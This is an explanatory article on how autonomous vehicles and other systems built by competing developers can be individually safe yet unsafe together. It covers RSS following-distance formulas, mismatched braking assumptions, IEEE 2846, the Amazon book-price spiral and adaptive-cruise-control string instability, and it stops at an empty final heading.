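# Safety when autonomous systems built by competing developers interact

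## The claim that interactions between autonomous systems need special attention

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, share-trading programs and software agents that buy things on a user's behalf. Engineers mostly assess such systems one at a time. A developer works out what could go wrong with its own car or drone and collects evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. The car then drives among cars built by other firms, whose internal workings its developer has usually never seen. Assessing whether two machines are safe when they interact is separate from assessing whether each is safe by itself, and engineers disagree about how much extra work it requires.

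### Terms

Definitions of autonomy vary a little. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York manual for engineers, defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions free from direct human control. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, deliberately left the word undefined in its guidance *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, because people can usually recognise an autonomous system even though a general definition is hard to write. An insulin pump is autonomous if it monitors a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose itself, but not if it only delivers the rate a nurse has set.

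An AS-AS interaction (AS stands for "autonomous system") occurs when the actions of one autonomous system affect what another does. For example, a driverless car might brake because a driverless van has pulled out in front of it. The systems don't need to exchange messages.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group of systems that none of them shows alone. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) give a simulated example in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. An autonomous car avoids a vehicle that follows a pre-programmed path. When a second autonomous car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and end positions, the two collide because each adjusts its path in response to the other. This single example shows that such collisions can happen, but not how often.

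A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless car, Hawkins and colleagues recommend an outline whose top claim is that the car is sufficiently safe throughout its life. This claim rests on claims that the car is safe in the conditions its designers planned for and stays safe if it strays outside them. Those rest in turn on a claim that the developer has found and dealt with the hazardous scenarios. A scenario combines an operation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, the car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car enters.

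In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that stops for a cyclist who is not there may cause a rear-end collision. Whether it does depends on what is following, so even a safety case for one car has to assume something about how others behave. They consider a system's interactions with other agents, including autonomous ones, but leave out the further implications of several autonomous systems collaborating.

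### Four kinds of encounter

A manned system is a vehicle or other machine whose actions a person chooses moment by moment. There are four kinds of encounter between two systems: both are manned, one is manned and the other autonomous, both are autonomous and from the same developer, or both are autonomous and from different developers.

| Encounter | What the parties know of each other | How fast they act |
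|---|---|---|
| Two manned systems | Neither driver knows the other, but both are people with similar training | Both at the pace of human perception and reaction |
| Manned with autonomous | The driver has little basis for guessing what the software will do; its developer can study how people drive | One at human pace, one at machine pace |
| Two autonomous systems, one developer | The developer holds both designs and can run them together | Both at machine pace, with timing that one organisation sets |
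| Two autonomous systems, different developers | Each developer sees the other's outward behaviour and whatever a shared standard discloses | Both at machine pace, with timing that neither developer controls alone |

In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) reject the popular idea that society could license autonomous systems as it licenses people, with courses and examinations. A driving test covers few situations, and it works because examiners can rely on the way people apply what they have learned to new cases. Machine-learning systems generalise differently, and a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change their output. Human drivers' shared way of generalising presumably also helps them predict one another. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects the car in front to brake, without knowing anything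 about who is driving it.

That help weakens when one side is a machine. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects pedestrians to judge a self-driving vehicle by watching its path, and thinks conventions for this may emerge in time, much as the reversing alarm did. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of documented incidents between autonomous vehicles and people, including emergency crews, concludes that a stopped vehicle is not necessarily safe in complex and urgent surroundings. The University of York's *2.4. Controlling interactions with other systems* warns that unsafe behaviour can emerge when an otherwise safe autonomous system interacts with another system, whether that system is autonomous or manually controlled.

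Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in their contribution to *2.4. Controlling interactions with other systems*, describe a quarry where a single organisation is in charge. Driverless carriers take crushed rock from one crusher to another, while people operate the excavator and the wheel loader that fill them. A fleet control system manages the traffic and sends each carrier its missions over a wireless network. The engineers apply a standard hazard study, in which they take an exchange, such as a position report, and use a list of guide words to ask what happens if it does not arrive, arrives late or has the wrong value. The method works on interactions because the analysts can get information about every part of the site.

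The problem can also arise between systems from the same developer. As the Safety Critical Systems Club notes, a manufacturer listing the external things its car must deal with may forget its own other cars. Those cars may be running different software versions, and cars that keep learning in service can come to behave differently while looking identical. The developer can at least test the versions against each other in a simulator, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

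When systems come from different developers, each developer's simulator lacks the others' designs. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, count 26 companies with permits to test automated vehicles on public roads in California, each of which keeps its designs confidential. Shared standards only partly make up for this missing information. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions that an automated car's safety model must make about how other road users move. As Li and colleagues point out, it does not prescribe how the car itself should behave or guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other.

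### The 2018 statement

Alexander and colleagues put this encounter among the hardest problems in their field. Writing on behalf of the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group, which the Safety Critical Systems Club set up to produce guidance, they sorted safety problems into three classes by apparent difficulty. They illustrated the classes with an imaginary medical system. This neural network, fixed after training, examines a patient's scan and either requests another image, starts an unpleasant treatment or gives the all-clear. Every wrong answer does some harm, so no answer is safe by default.

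Problems "close to solving" are beyond current practice but have a plausible path to a solution. For the scanner, one such problem is checking that the images it receives in use resemble the images it learned from. This means comparing two statistical distributions. Engineers have techniques to detect a shift in the images, in how common each diagnosis is, or in the relation between image and diagnosis, but they have yet to decide how well those techniques must perform when a patient's safety depends on them.

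For problems in the class "not clear how to solve", several approaches compete and none is clearly the way forward. One such problem is that the people who validate the network need data independent of the developers' data, but nobody has established how much independence is enough. Another is how to hand control of a car back to its driver in an emergency. Alexander and colleagues thought that solving problems in this class would probably allow society to deploy a range of useful systems.

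The last class, "not demonstrably solvable", covers problems for which nobody has shown that a solution exists and there are reasons to suspect that none does. It contains systems that may learn dangerous habits while in use, unforeseen threats, new kinds of computer hardware, and interaction between independently designed autonomous systems. The working group proposed to say plainly that these problems were not currently tractable, so that developers would not waste effort on them, and to leave them to basic research.

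The short passage on interaction describes a hypothetical road system with many kinds of self-driving car from competing manufacturers. Each car is considered safe, in some sense, in isolation, but the mixture produces unexpected situations that may be dangerous. The passage cites flash crashes, sudden price collapses that simple trading algorithms can cause by interacting, as a precedent, but notes that safety was not at stake there. It then suggests that a central authority could simulate all the systems together, and immediately lists difficulties with this idea.

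The argument for this claim consists of a thought experiment and an analogy. The medical example does not support the claim, because the scanner never interacts with another autonomous system. Later work supports part of the claim. Cavaleri and colleagues produced the imagined situation in miniature, although the collision did not depend on the cars having different makers. Li and colleagues prove that agents that are each safe alongside a common reference agent can be unsafe alongside each other.

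The classification has held up less well. By 2022 the working group had made interaction an objective for developers ("Interactions preserve platform safety") and suggested ways to meet it. The guidance has since reached a fourth version, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024). Li and colleagues describe which agents should pass a test against published reference agents if all the agents that pass are to be safe together. A problem with several candidate methods, none clearly the best, fits the 2018 description "not clear how to solve", which is still serious but different from suspecting that no solution exists.

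### The case for no special treatment

People who think ordinary safety engineering is enough can argue that roads work tolerably when human drivers meet, so they ought to work better when both drivers are machines. Human drivers get tired, look at their phones and lose patience. A program does none of this, and it applies the same rule at any hour. It also updates its plan constantly. FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner that Cavaleri and colleagues tested, recomputes the car's path at every control cycle, in simulations that advance a tenth of a second at a time.

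Road safety has also never depended on drivers knowing how strangers think. New drivers are tested one at a time, and they can join millions of others because they learn the traffic code, keep their distance and allow for other people's mistakes. A driverless car that can cope with human drivers should have little trouble with a machine that signals, holds its lane and obeys the speed limit. On this view, it can treat another firm's car like any other moving object and keep the usual safety margins.

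The Safety Critical Systems Club itself suggests that developers can treat other makers' systems as "essentially unpredictable" and test that their own system holds up regardless. One suitable tool is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Li and colleagues describe, which sets the minimum distances a car must keep under worst-case assumptions about how others can move. Much of any safety case is also familiar work. Hawkins and colleagues separate the parts that autonomy changes from the parts that any system would need.

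The electricity grid is the best precedent for this side. Small generators from many manufacturers connect to the same grid under a common standard, and each type of device must pass tests on its own under the same set of grid conditions. Li and colleagues say this works in practice but comes with no formal guarantee for the grid as a whole. Engineers have worked without that kind of guarantee before.

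Digital Trends quotes the then chief executive of Argo AI, which Ford commissioned to build its automated driving system, on the first time several driving systems shared a test course under the same rules of the road. He remembered their interactions as "surprisingly human-like" and free of problems. His recollection is weak evidence because he had a driving system to sell. The same article reports that AI developers and safety advocates regard a single driving system for everyone as the safest path, which suggests that they see some risk in mixing systems.

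The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* disagrees with the sceptics. It states on its page that current safety practice and standards do not adequately address autonomous systems. But that claim is about autonomy in general, and a group that exists to write new guidance would be expected to make it. The sceptics' argument therefore has to be judged on its own reasoning.

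Its weakest step is the inference from how automated cars perform among human drivers to how they would perform with each other. Human drivers often make allowances for an automated car. When it hesitates oddly, for example, the person behind slows down or goes around it. People are therefore probably responsible for some of the safety in automated cars' record, and two automated cars would have to manage without that help. The simulated collision does not settle the matter. It gives good reason to distrust tests against scripted traffic, which can hide problems, but human drivers respond to the other car and scripted ones do not.

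Experience on the road is a poor substitute for analysis. Alexander and colleagues reject accumulated mileage as proof of safety because any change to the system invalidates the evidence. When automated cars from different developers share the road, a change to a competitor's system could also invalidate it, and Li and colleagues note that a single over-the-air update can alter two million vehicles overnight.

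Treating every other machine as unpredictable also has drawbacks. A car that allows for anything another machine might do must leave large gaps or fall back on stopping, and the Safety Critical Systems Club gives motorway lanes and level crossings as places where a stopped car is not safe. How serious these drawbacks are depends on how much worse the other machine might behave than a person would, and neither side has figures for that.

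Scepticism about this claim is a reasonable default, and anyone who wants to argue against it has to answer two questions. First, what changes when neither party is a person, given that drivers have always shared the road with strangers? Second, what difference does it make that the developers are rivals, when a single developer that owned both machines could test them together on a track?

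## Why two systems that are each safe can be unsafe together

A driverless car cannot prevent every crash by its own actions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the others close in, the middle car cannot prevent a crash. This arrangement occurs on every road with more than two lanes, so a developer could rule it out only by not letting the car drive.

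### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Developers therefore make conditional claims: the car will not cause a crash as long as others stay within stated limits. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe each car by a pair of sets, *A* and *G*. *A* contains the behaviours that the developer assumes of everyone else. *G* contains the behaviours that the car keeps to, provided that everyone else stays within *A*. A group of cars is compatible if each car's guarantees fall inside every other car's assumptions:

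$$G_j \subseteq A_i \quad \text{for every two different cars } i \text{ and } j$$

One developer might guarantee that its car never brakes harder than 10 m/s², a loss of 10 metres per second of speed each second. Another might design its car on the assumption that no car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s². Each developer can support its own safety case with sound evidence, but the cars are incompatible because the first may brake at 9 m/s² when the second is behind it.

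Neither company would find this problem by checking its own work. Someone has to compare each company's guarantees with the other's assumptions. For the 26 companies that Li and colleagues counted in California, checking every pair in both directions would take 650 comparisons.

Each car's good behaviour depends on the other's, so mathematicians avoid circular reasoning by working forward in time. If every car starts out safe, and each keeps its guarantee for the next instant provided that the others have kept theirs so far, then no car can be the first to fail. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) contains a proof of this kind for a set of vehicles that a common program coordinates, using their positions and speeds. One designer can make all the contracts in such a set fit together. With rival designers, failures can spread, because a broken assumption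 cancels the guarantee that depended on it, and that may break another designer's assumption in turn.

The conditions a car is designed for include assumptions about other traffic, and Hawkins and colleagues want developers to show that the car can detect when it has left those conditions. This is reasonable for heavy rain, which a car can sense, but it helps much less with the braking limit of a rival developer's car, which can't be sensed until that car brakes.

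### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driving rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) express such assumptions as mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed RSS at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They started from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned it into five rules for drivers:

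- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give right of way, and do not insist on taking it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats these rules as a contract between road users. Each must follow them and can plan on the assumption that the others will too.

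For one car following another in a single lane, the rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive it from a bad case. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower is speeding up at that moment, takes a while to respond, and then brakes as weakly as the rules permit. The gap it needs is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right)$$

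| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | Speed of the follower (the rear car) | 20 m/s |
| $v_f$ | Speed of the leader (the front car) | 20 m/s |
| $\rho$ | Response time before the follower brakes | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | Hardest acceleration by the follower during that time | 3 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | Weakest braking by the follower afterwards | 6 m/s² |
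| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | Hardest braking by the leader that the follower's developer allows for | 8 m/s² |

The terms $v_r\rho$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2$ together give the distance the follower covers before its brakes act, and the fraction after them is its braking distance. The formula subtracts the leader's braking distance because the leader also moves forward while it stops.

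When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the follower may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during the response time, and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The leader must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ while the gap is unsafe.

Under the no-collision theorem, cars on a multi-lane road never collide if all of them obey these duties, and similar ones for sideways movement, at all times. The proof goes through time in steps. Two cars can collide only after a period when they are too close, but each such period begins at a safe distance, and the required responses prevent contact until it ends. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same-lane case in KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. In that case, a failure is therefore more likely to come from unmet conditions than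 from faulty logic.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Every car must follow the rules at all times. No leader may brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, and in the simple single-lane version no car may reverse. The lanes must share the same geometry, because junctions and roundabouts need further rules about priority. The cars must know the relevant positions and speeds. The proof also assumes that the follower's braking, $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, is weaker than the leader's.

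Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a crash without that last condition. Suppose a developer sets the numbers for a heavy lorry in front that can brake at only 6 m/s², while its own car brakes at 10 m/s². With the other values from the table, the formula gives a gap of about 0.15 m, since the car needs less room to stop than the lorry does. But the car gains 1.1 m on the lorry in the half second before the car starts braking, so it hits the lorry before it brakes. The corrected formula gives a gap of about 3.7 m.

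An extra rule that looks harmless can also invalidate the safety proof. RSS lets a car calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and then apply the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would stop working if a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, because it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same moment. A firm could add such a rule to its own cars as a courtesy to other drivers.

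Finally, the theorem assumes that every car uses the same values. Hasuo quotes a set with a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, which gives a gap of 34.1 m at 20 m/s, whereas the values in the table give 23.9 m. Published accounts also differ about what $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ means. Hasuo takes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Koopman and colleagues take it as the least that the follower's brakes can deliver. Two firms could both truthfully say that they follow RSS and still keep different distances. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. A developer can't set them for anyone else, so *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules from the viewpoint of a single car,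 although RSS addresses them to all vehicles.

### Two cars with different numbers

Both cars in the example travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The follower covers 10.4 m before its brakes act and another 38.5 m while braking. A leader that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m. The follower therefore keeps a gap of 23.9 m.

A pedestrian steps out, and the leader, built by another firm, brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 m. Its developer had good reason to allow such hard braking, because a limit of 8 m/s² would have added 5 m to the stopping distance. Koopman and colleagues likewise argue that overly strict braking limits cause other kinds of crashes. The leader's developer also assumes in its safety case that any vehicle behind has left enough room for such a stop.

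The follower would have needed 28.9 m to avoid a collision, so it is 5 m short. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the back of the leader at √(2 × 6 × 5), or about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), even though both cars behaved exactly as their safety cases described.

It is hard to say whose fault this is, because the leader braked harder than RSS permits under the follower's numbers, while the follower was too close under the leader's. Hasuo argues that RSS can help settle liability because whoever broke the rules is responsible, but that only works if everyone agrees on one set of numbers.

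The crash also requires some bad luck. If the follower had been holding a steady speed when the leader braked, it would have stopped with about half a metre to spare. It would also have stopped in time if it had braked at 6.9 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² its developer assumed. A broken assumption removes the guarantee of safety without making a collision certain, so two incompatible designs could share the road for a long time before anyone noticed the problem.

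The same problem can arise when a person drives the car in front. A person in a car with good tyres might also brake at 10 m/s², and Koopman and colleagues list the driver's leg strength among the things that affect braking. Software in the lead car probably changes two things. First, most people seldom use all the braking their car has, whereas a program will use it whenever its calculations require it. Second, a software setting can be the same in every car of a model, so if a following car's assumption about braking is wrong for one of them, it may well be wrong for all of them.

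Agreeing on the numbers would not remove every mismatch. In an example from Phan-Minh and colleagues, two cars approach a junction on a yellow light, and each has a correct description of the other's priorities. The first car's software wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red and that the other car will slow down for it. The second car's software correctly predicts that there is time to get through. The first car stops, the second drives on, and they collide, because the unstated assumption that both cars had the same information was false.

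### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), lists assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. In an overview of the near-final draft, IEEE (2022) defined this as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. A pedestrian on the pavement could jump into the road at any moment, but drivers do not plan for that every time they pass one.

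The assumptions differ by scenario. A developer whose car is following another vehicle must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle brakes. If there is also a vehicle behind, the developer must assume limits on how hard it accelerates, how weakly it brakes and how slowly it responds. The junction scenario includes other road users who ignore their right of way or give it up.

In that overview, these limits are inequalities without numbers. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, gives methods for choosing and checking the values (IEEE, 2024). According to IEEE, regulations contained only two such assumptions in January 2022. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems classed any braking above 5 m/s² by the system itself as an emergency manoeuvre. So one developer could assume that vehicles in front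 brake at no more than 8 m/s² while another sells cars that brake at 10 m/s², and the standard's list alone would not reveal the problem.

IEEE 2846 covers other automated vehicles but gives them no special treatment. The overview sorts other road users into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users, and vehicles, "human-driven or ADS-operated" (ADS means automated driving system). A driverless van and a van with a driver are in the same category and have the same kinds of limit.

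This is tidy, but it doesn't fit well with a definition that depends on how often something happens. Researchers can measure how hard people brake, and the working group reviewed 30 documents on how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move. The figures for human drivers presumably change slowly, but a rival's next software update can change how often its car brakes at 10 m/s².

The recent revisions have not obviously changed this. IEEE (2026) lists an amendment, IEEE 2846a, as published in May 2026, with the formal reissue due that summer. The amendment's project description, which accompanies IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, adds merging lanes, lane changes and guidelines for building complex scenarios out of simple ones. It also includes additional road users, without naming them, but mentions no separate assumptions for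 automated vehicles. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, places errors of perception and prediction outside the scope of both the original standard and the amendment, so neither would cover the yellow-light collision.

### The cost of assuming the worst

In the braking example, the follower's developer could have assumed a braking rate for the car ahead that no rival's car could exceed. The RSS formula shows that this would lengthen the minimum gap and so reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. The table uses the same two cars at 20 m/s. Its traffic figures assume a lane full of identical cars, each 5 m long and keeping exactly the minimum gap, so a real lane would carry fewer.

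| What the follower's developer allows for | Gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,490 |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 28.9 m | 2,120 |
| Leader brakes at up to 10 m/s², own brakes deliver only 4 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| Leader stops instantly | 48.9 m | 1,340 |
| Leader stops instantly, own brakes deliver only 4 m/s² | 68.2 m | 980 |

The sceptic has a good case on this one assumption. Raising the figure from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by about 15% and prevents the collision described above, and the German rule shows that a regulator can simply announce such a figure.

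The worst case is higher than 10 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1g (about 9.8 m/s²), but that better tyres, upgraded brakes and even low tyre pressure can raise the limit. A leading car that hits something solid slows down much faster than brakes could slow it. Only an assumption of infinite deceleration covers every case, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because the follower would have to treat every car in front as stationary. In the table, that assumption removes 46% of the lane's capacity, before any allowance for the follower's own brakes being wet or worn.

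Large gaps have other drawbacks. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) warns that excessive caution would slow traffic and annoy other drivers. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) calls the original RSS strategy unsatisfactory for traffic efficiency, even without worst-case numbers. *Rules of the Road* (2020) points out that cars that all stopped forever would be perfectly safe. A useful set of rules must therefore also guarantee that cars make progress.

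A car can also keep its distance only from the car in front. It cannot make the car behind keep back, and if it leaves a 49 m gap on a busy road, somebody will probably move into it. Keeping a safe distance is even harder when changing lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car that moves over only when the gap is so large that nobody else would have to adjust, and they conclude that in most societies it would block traffic. To merge in dense traffic, a car has to rely on someone else making room, so its developer has to assume some cooperation as well as some bad behaviour.

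Koopman and colleagues propose improving on a single worst case by dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, and proving safety in each one with its own strict limits. The car would leave a huge gap only where road conditions require it. The remaining risk is that the car misjudges which region it is in. They suggest that radio messages between vehicles could help, and a leader's true braking limit would be very useful to send. With that figure, the follower in the example could have kept 28.9 m behind this leader and a shorter gap behind others. But the follower's developer cannot measure this limit by following the leader in normal driving, so it would have to come from the leader's developer, a competitor.

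## How independently written rules amplify each other

The two cars in the braking example collide because of one wrong assumption at one moment. Programs can also do harm gradually, when each keeps responding to the other's last move. Even if every response is small and reasonable, the total effect can grow without limit.

### A $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, from Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes this in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

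Eisen watched the page for some days and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just below it. Some hours later, the other seller raised its own price to 1.270589 times the new figure. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At 27% a round, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds, or less than two months. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day the undercutting seller cut its price to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the other seller's price soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much.

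Engineers call this product the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. A disturbance grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. With this undercut, any markup above about 0.17% would have pushed the prices up.

Neither rule is faulty on its own. A seller who has the book and wants to offer the lowest price has good reason to undercut the rival slightly. Eisen guesses that the other seller had no copy and had to charge enough to buy one from a rival if someone ordered it. Either rule gives a steady price if the rival's price doesn't change. In assume-guarantee terms, each seller assumed that the other's price did not depend on its own.

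Either seller could easily have prevented this spiral. A price ceiling would have stopped it without any knowledge of the rival, and each could also have worked out the other's rule from public prices, as Eisen did. People also had weeks to notice, because the loop repeated only once a day, whereas share-trading programs can react to each other many times a second.

### How a line of cars amplifies a slowdown

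Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed when the road ahead is clear and follows a slower car at a chosen time gap. It is a limited autonomous system that works the accelerator and brakes by itself but needs a driver to supervise it. Many ordinary cars have it, so researchers have been able to test how groups of these cars behave when using it.

In a line of cars, a slowdown passes back from car to car, and each car multiplies it by its own gain. This is not a loop, because the car in front does not respond to those behind. If each car slows 1.2 times as much as the one ahead, the slowdown after eight cars is 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, times as large. A drop of 5 km/h at the front becomes more than 21 km/h at the back.

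A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes back. For small disturbances, this means that no car amplifies the speed fluctuations of the car ahead at any frequency. A car can smooth out quick changes in speed and still exaggerate slow ones. Even slight amplification compounds over a long line. *NOVA* (2026), a study of mathematical models of driving, gives a calculation in which each vehicle amplifies 90-second fluctuations by 0.65%. This makes them 14% larger after 20 vehicles, and at the same rate they would nearly double after 100.

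Gain rises above 1 when cars respond late. Suppose a car slows from 20 to 18 m/s and its follower makes the same change 1.5 seconds later. The follower gets 3 m closer in that time. If it keeps a time gap of 1.2 seconds, it needs 2.4 m less distance at the lower speed, so it ends up 0.6 m too close. To recover that distance, it must drop below 18 m/s for a while, so the next car behind faces a bigger slowdown than the follower did. Responses are late because sensors take time to measure the car ahead, and the engine and brakes take time to act. A designer may also slow the response on purpose to make it gentler.

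A test of one car would not reveal the problem. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews the mathematics, including a simple model in which a car chooses its speed according to the gap in front of it. Such a car always settles down behind a leader at constant speed, whatever its settings, but a line of them is string stable only if the time gap is at least twice the time each car takes to adjust its speed. With a time gap of 1.2 seconds and an adjustment time of 1 second, each car's gain reaches about 1.09 for fluctuations that repeat every 11 seconds, so eight such cars in a line double them.

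### Tests with cars on the market

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove through set changes of speed while the test car followed under cruise control, for more than 1,200 miles in all. The researchers had no access to the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a model to the recorded movements:

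$$\dot{v}(t) = k_1\left[s(t-\tau) - \eta - t_h v(t)\right] + k_2\left[v_{\text{lead}}(t-\tau) - v(t)\right]$$

The left side is the follower's acceleration. On the right, $v$ is its speed, $s$ is the gap, $\eta$ is the gap it would keep at a standstill, $t_h$ is its time gap and $\tau$ is the sensing delay. The numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car corrects errors in its gap and differences in speed. According to the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable at both their closest and widest following settings.

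In the fitted model of one full-size saloon at its closest setting, the largest gain is about 1.28. Removing the 0.95-second delay would lower it to about 1.13, which is still too high. Weak corrections account for the remaining excess. This fits Korbmacher and colleagues' explanation that unstable commercial systems result from manufacturers putting comfort and smooth driving first.

Gunter and colleagues then put seven of these saloons in a line behind a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each car behind it slowed more than the one ahead. The last car had lost 25 mph when its cruise control reached its minimum operating speed and handed control back to the driver. On average, the drop in speed grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would lose 21 mph, so it understated the instability.

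Keeping a safe distance does not prevent this amplification. By the fitted values, the saloon follows at about 24.4 m when travelling at 20 m/s, slightly more than the 23.9 m that the RSS formula gave in the earlier example. The amplification also occurs without competing developers. All seven followers were the same model, so their manufacturer could have discovered it with its own cars on a test track.

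Lines of cars from different manufacturers behave in much the same way. In *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019) drove seven cars from BMW, Mercedes, Audi and Tesla about 465 km across the Netherlands, mostly on motorways, with both cruise control and automatic steering switched on. At one point the leader slowed from 100 to about 70 km/h, and the last car slowed to about 40 km/h. In a tunnel, a vehicle in front of the group slowed to 80 km/h, and the last car dropped below 40 km/h while the surrounding traffic was flowing freely, which a driver coming up behind did not expect.

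The most dangerous moments came when the leader slowed, sped up and slowed again. Cars at the back were still accelerating to catch up when those at the front were already braking. The systems did not always detect the braking in time, and drivers stepped in to avoid a collision. Knoop and colleagues concluded that these systems were unsuitable for lines of more than three or four cars. They had formed the line deliberately, with a professional driving instructor in each car and permission to stay in the left lane, so the trip does not show how often such lines form.

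The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most varied tests. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested ten cars from seven brands in several orders at a proving ground in Hungary. On a nearly flat circular track, the lead car braked and returned to its original speed of 30 or 40 km/h. When every car used its shortest time-gap setting, the slowdown more than doubled between the second car and the last. At the longest setting it shrank by almost half, and at the medium setting it stayed about the same.

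On a track with bends and slopes, the typical disturbance was larger at the back of the line than near the front at every gap setting, even the longest. The leader tried to hold a constant speed, so the disturbances came from the road. In one run at the shortest gap, the first car slowed to 26 km/h at the foot of a slope and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. Nobody crashed in these tests, but drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times. The researchers, who were riding in the cars, doubted that even expert drivers could have avoided crashes if the leader had braked harder.

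Longer gaps also reduced the flow of traffic, and only the shortest setting matched human drivers' flow of about 2,000 cars an hour. But the shortest setting also lost the most flow after a disturbance. In one test, when the leader slowed briefly from 40 to 20 km/h, flow at that setting was 407 cars an hour lower while the line sped up again than while it slowed down. The difference was 106 at the medium gap and 4 at the longest. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum time gap that is just long enough for stability.

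More recent publications don't show that newer systems have solved the problem. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, report that current cars may not even achieve platoon stability, a weaker property that concerns a limited group of cars behind a leader. The 2025 review by Korbmacher and colleagues concludes that commercial systems are not string stable, and *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting how lines of vehicles move, describes them as "not necessarily string stable", but both rely on earlier tests. The three experiments described above used cars from 2016 to 2019, so they are poor evidence about cars sold in 2026 and even weaker evidence about driverless taxis, which have more sensors and different software.

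### Comparison with human drivers

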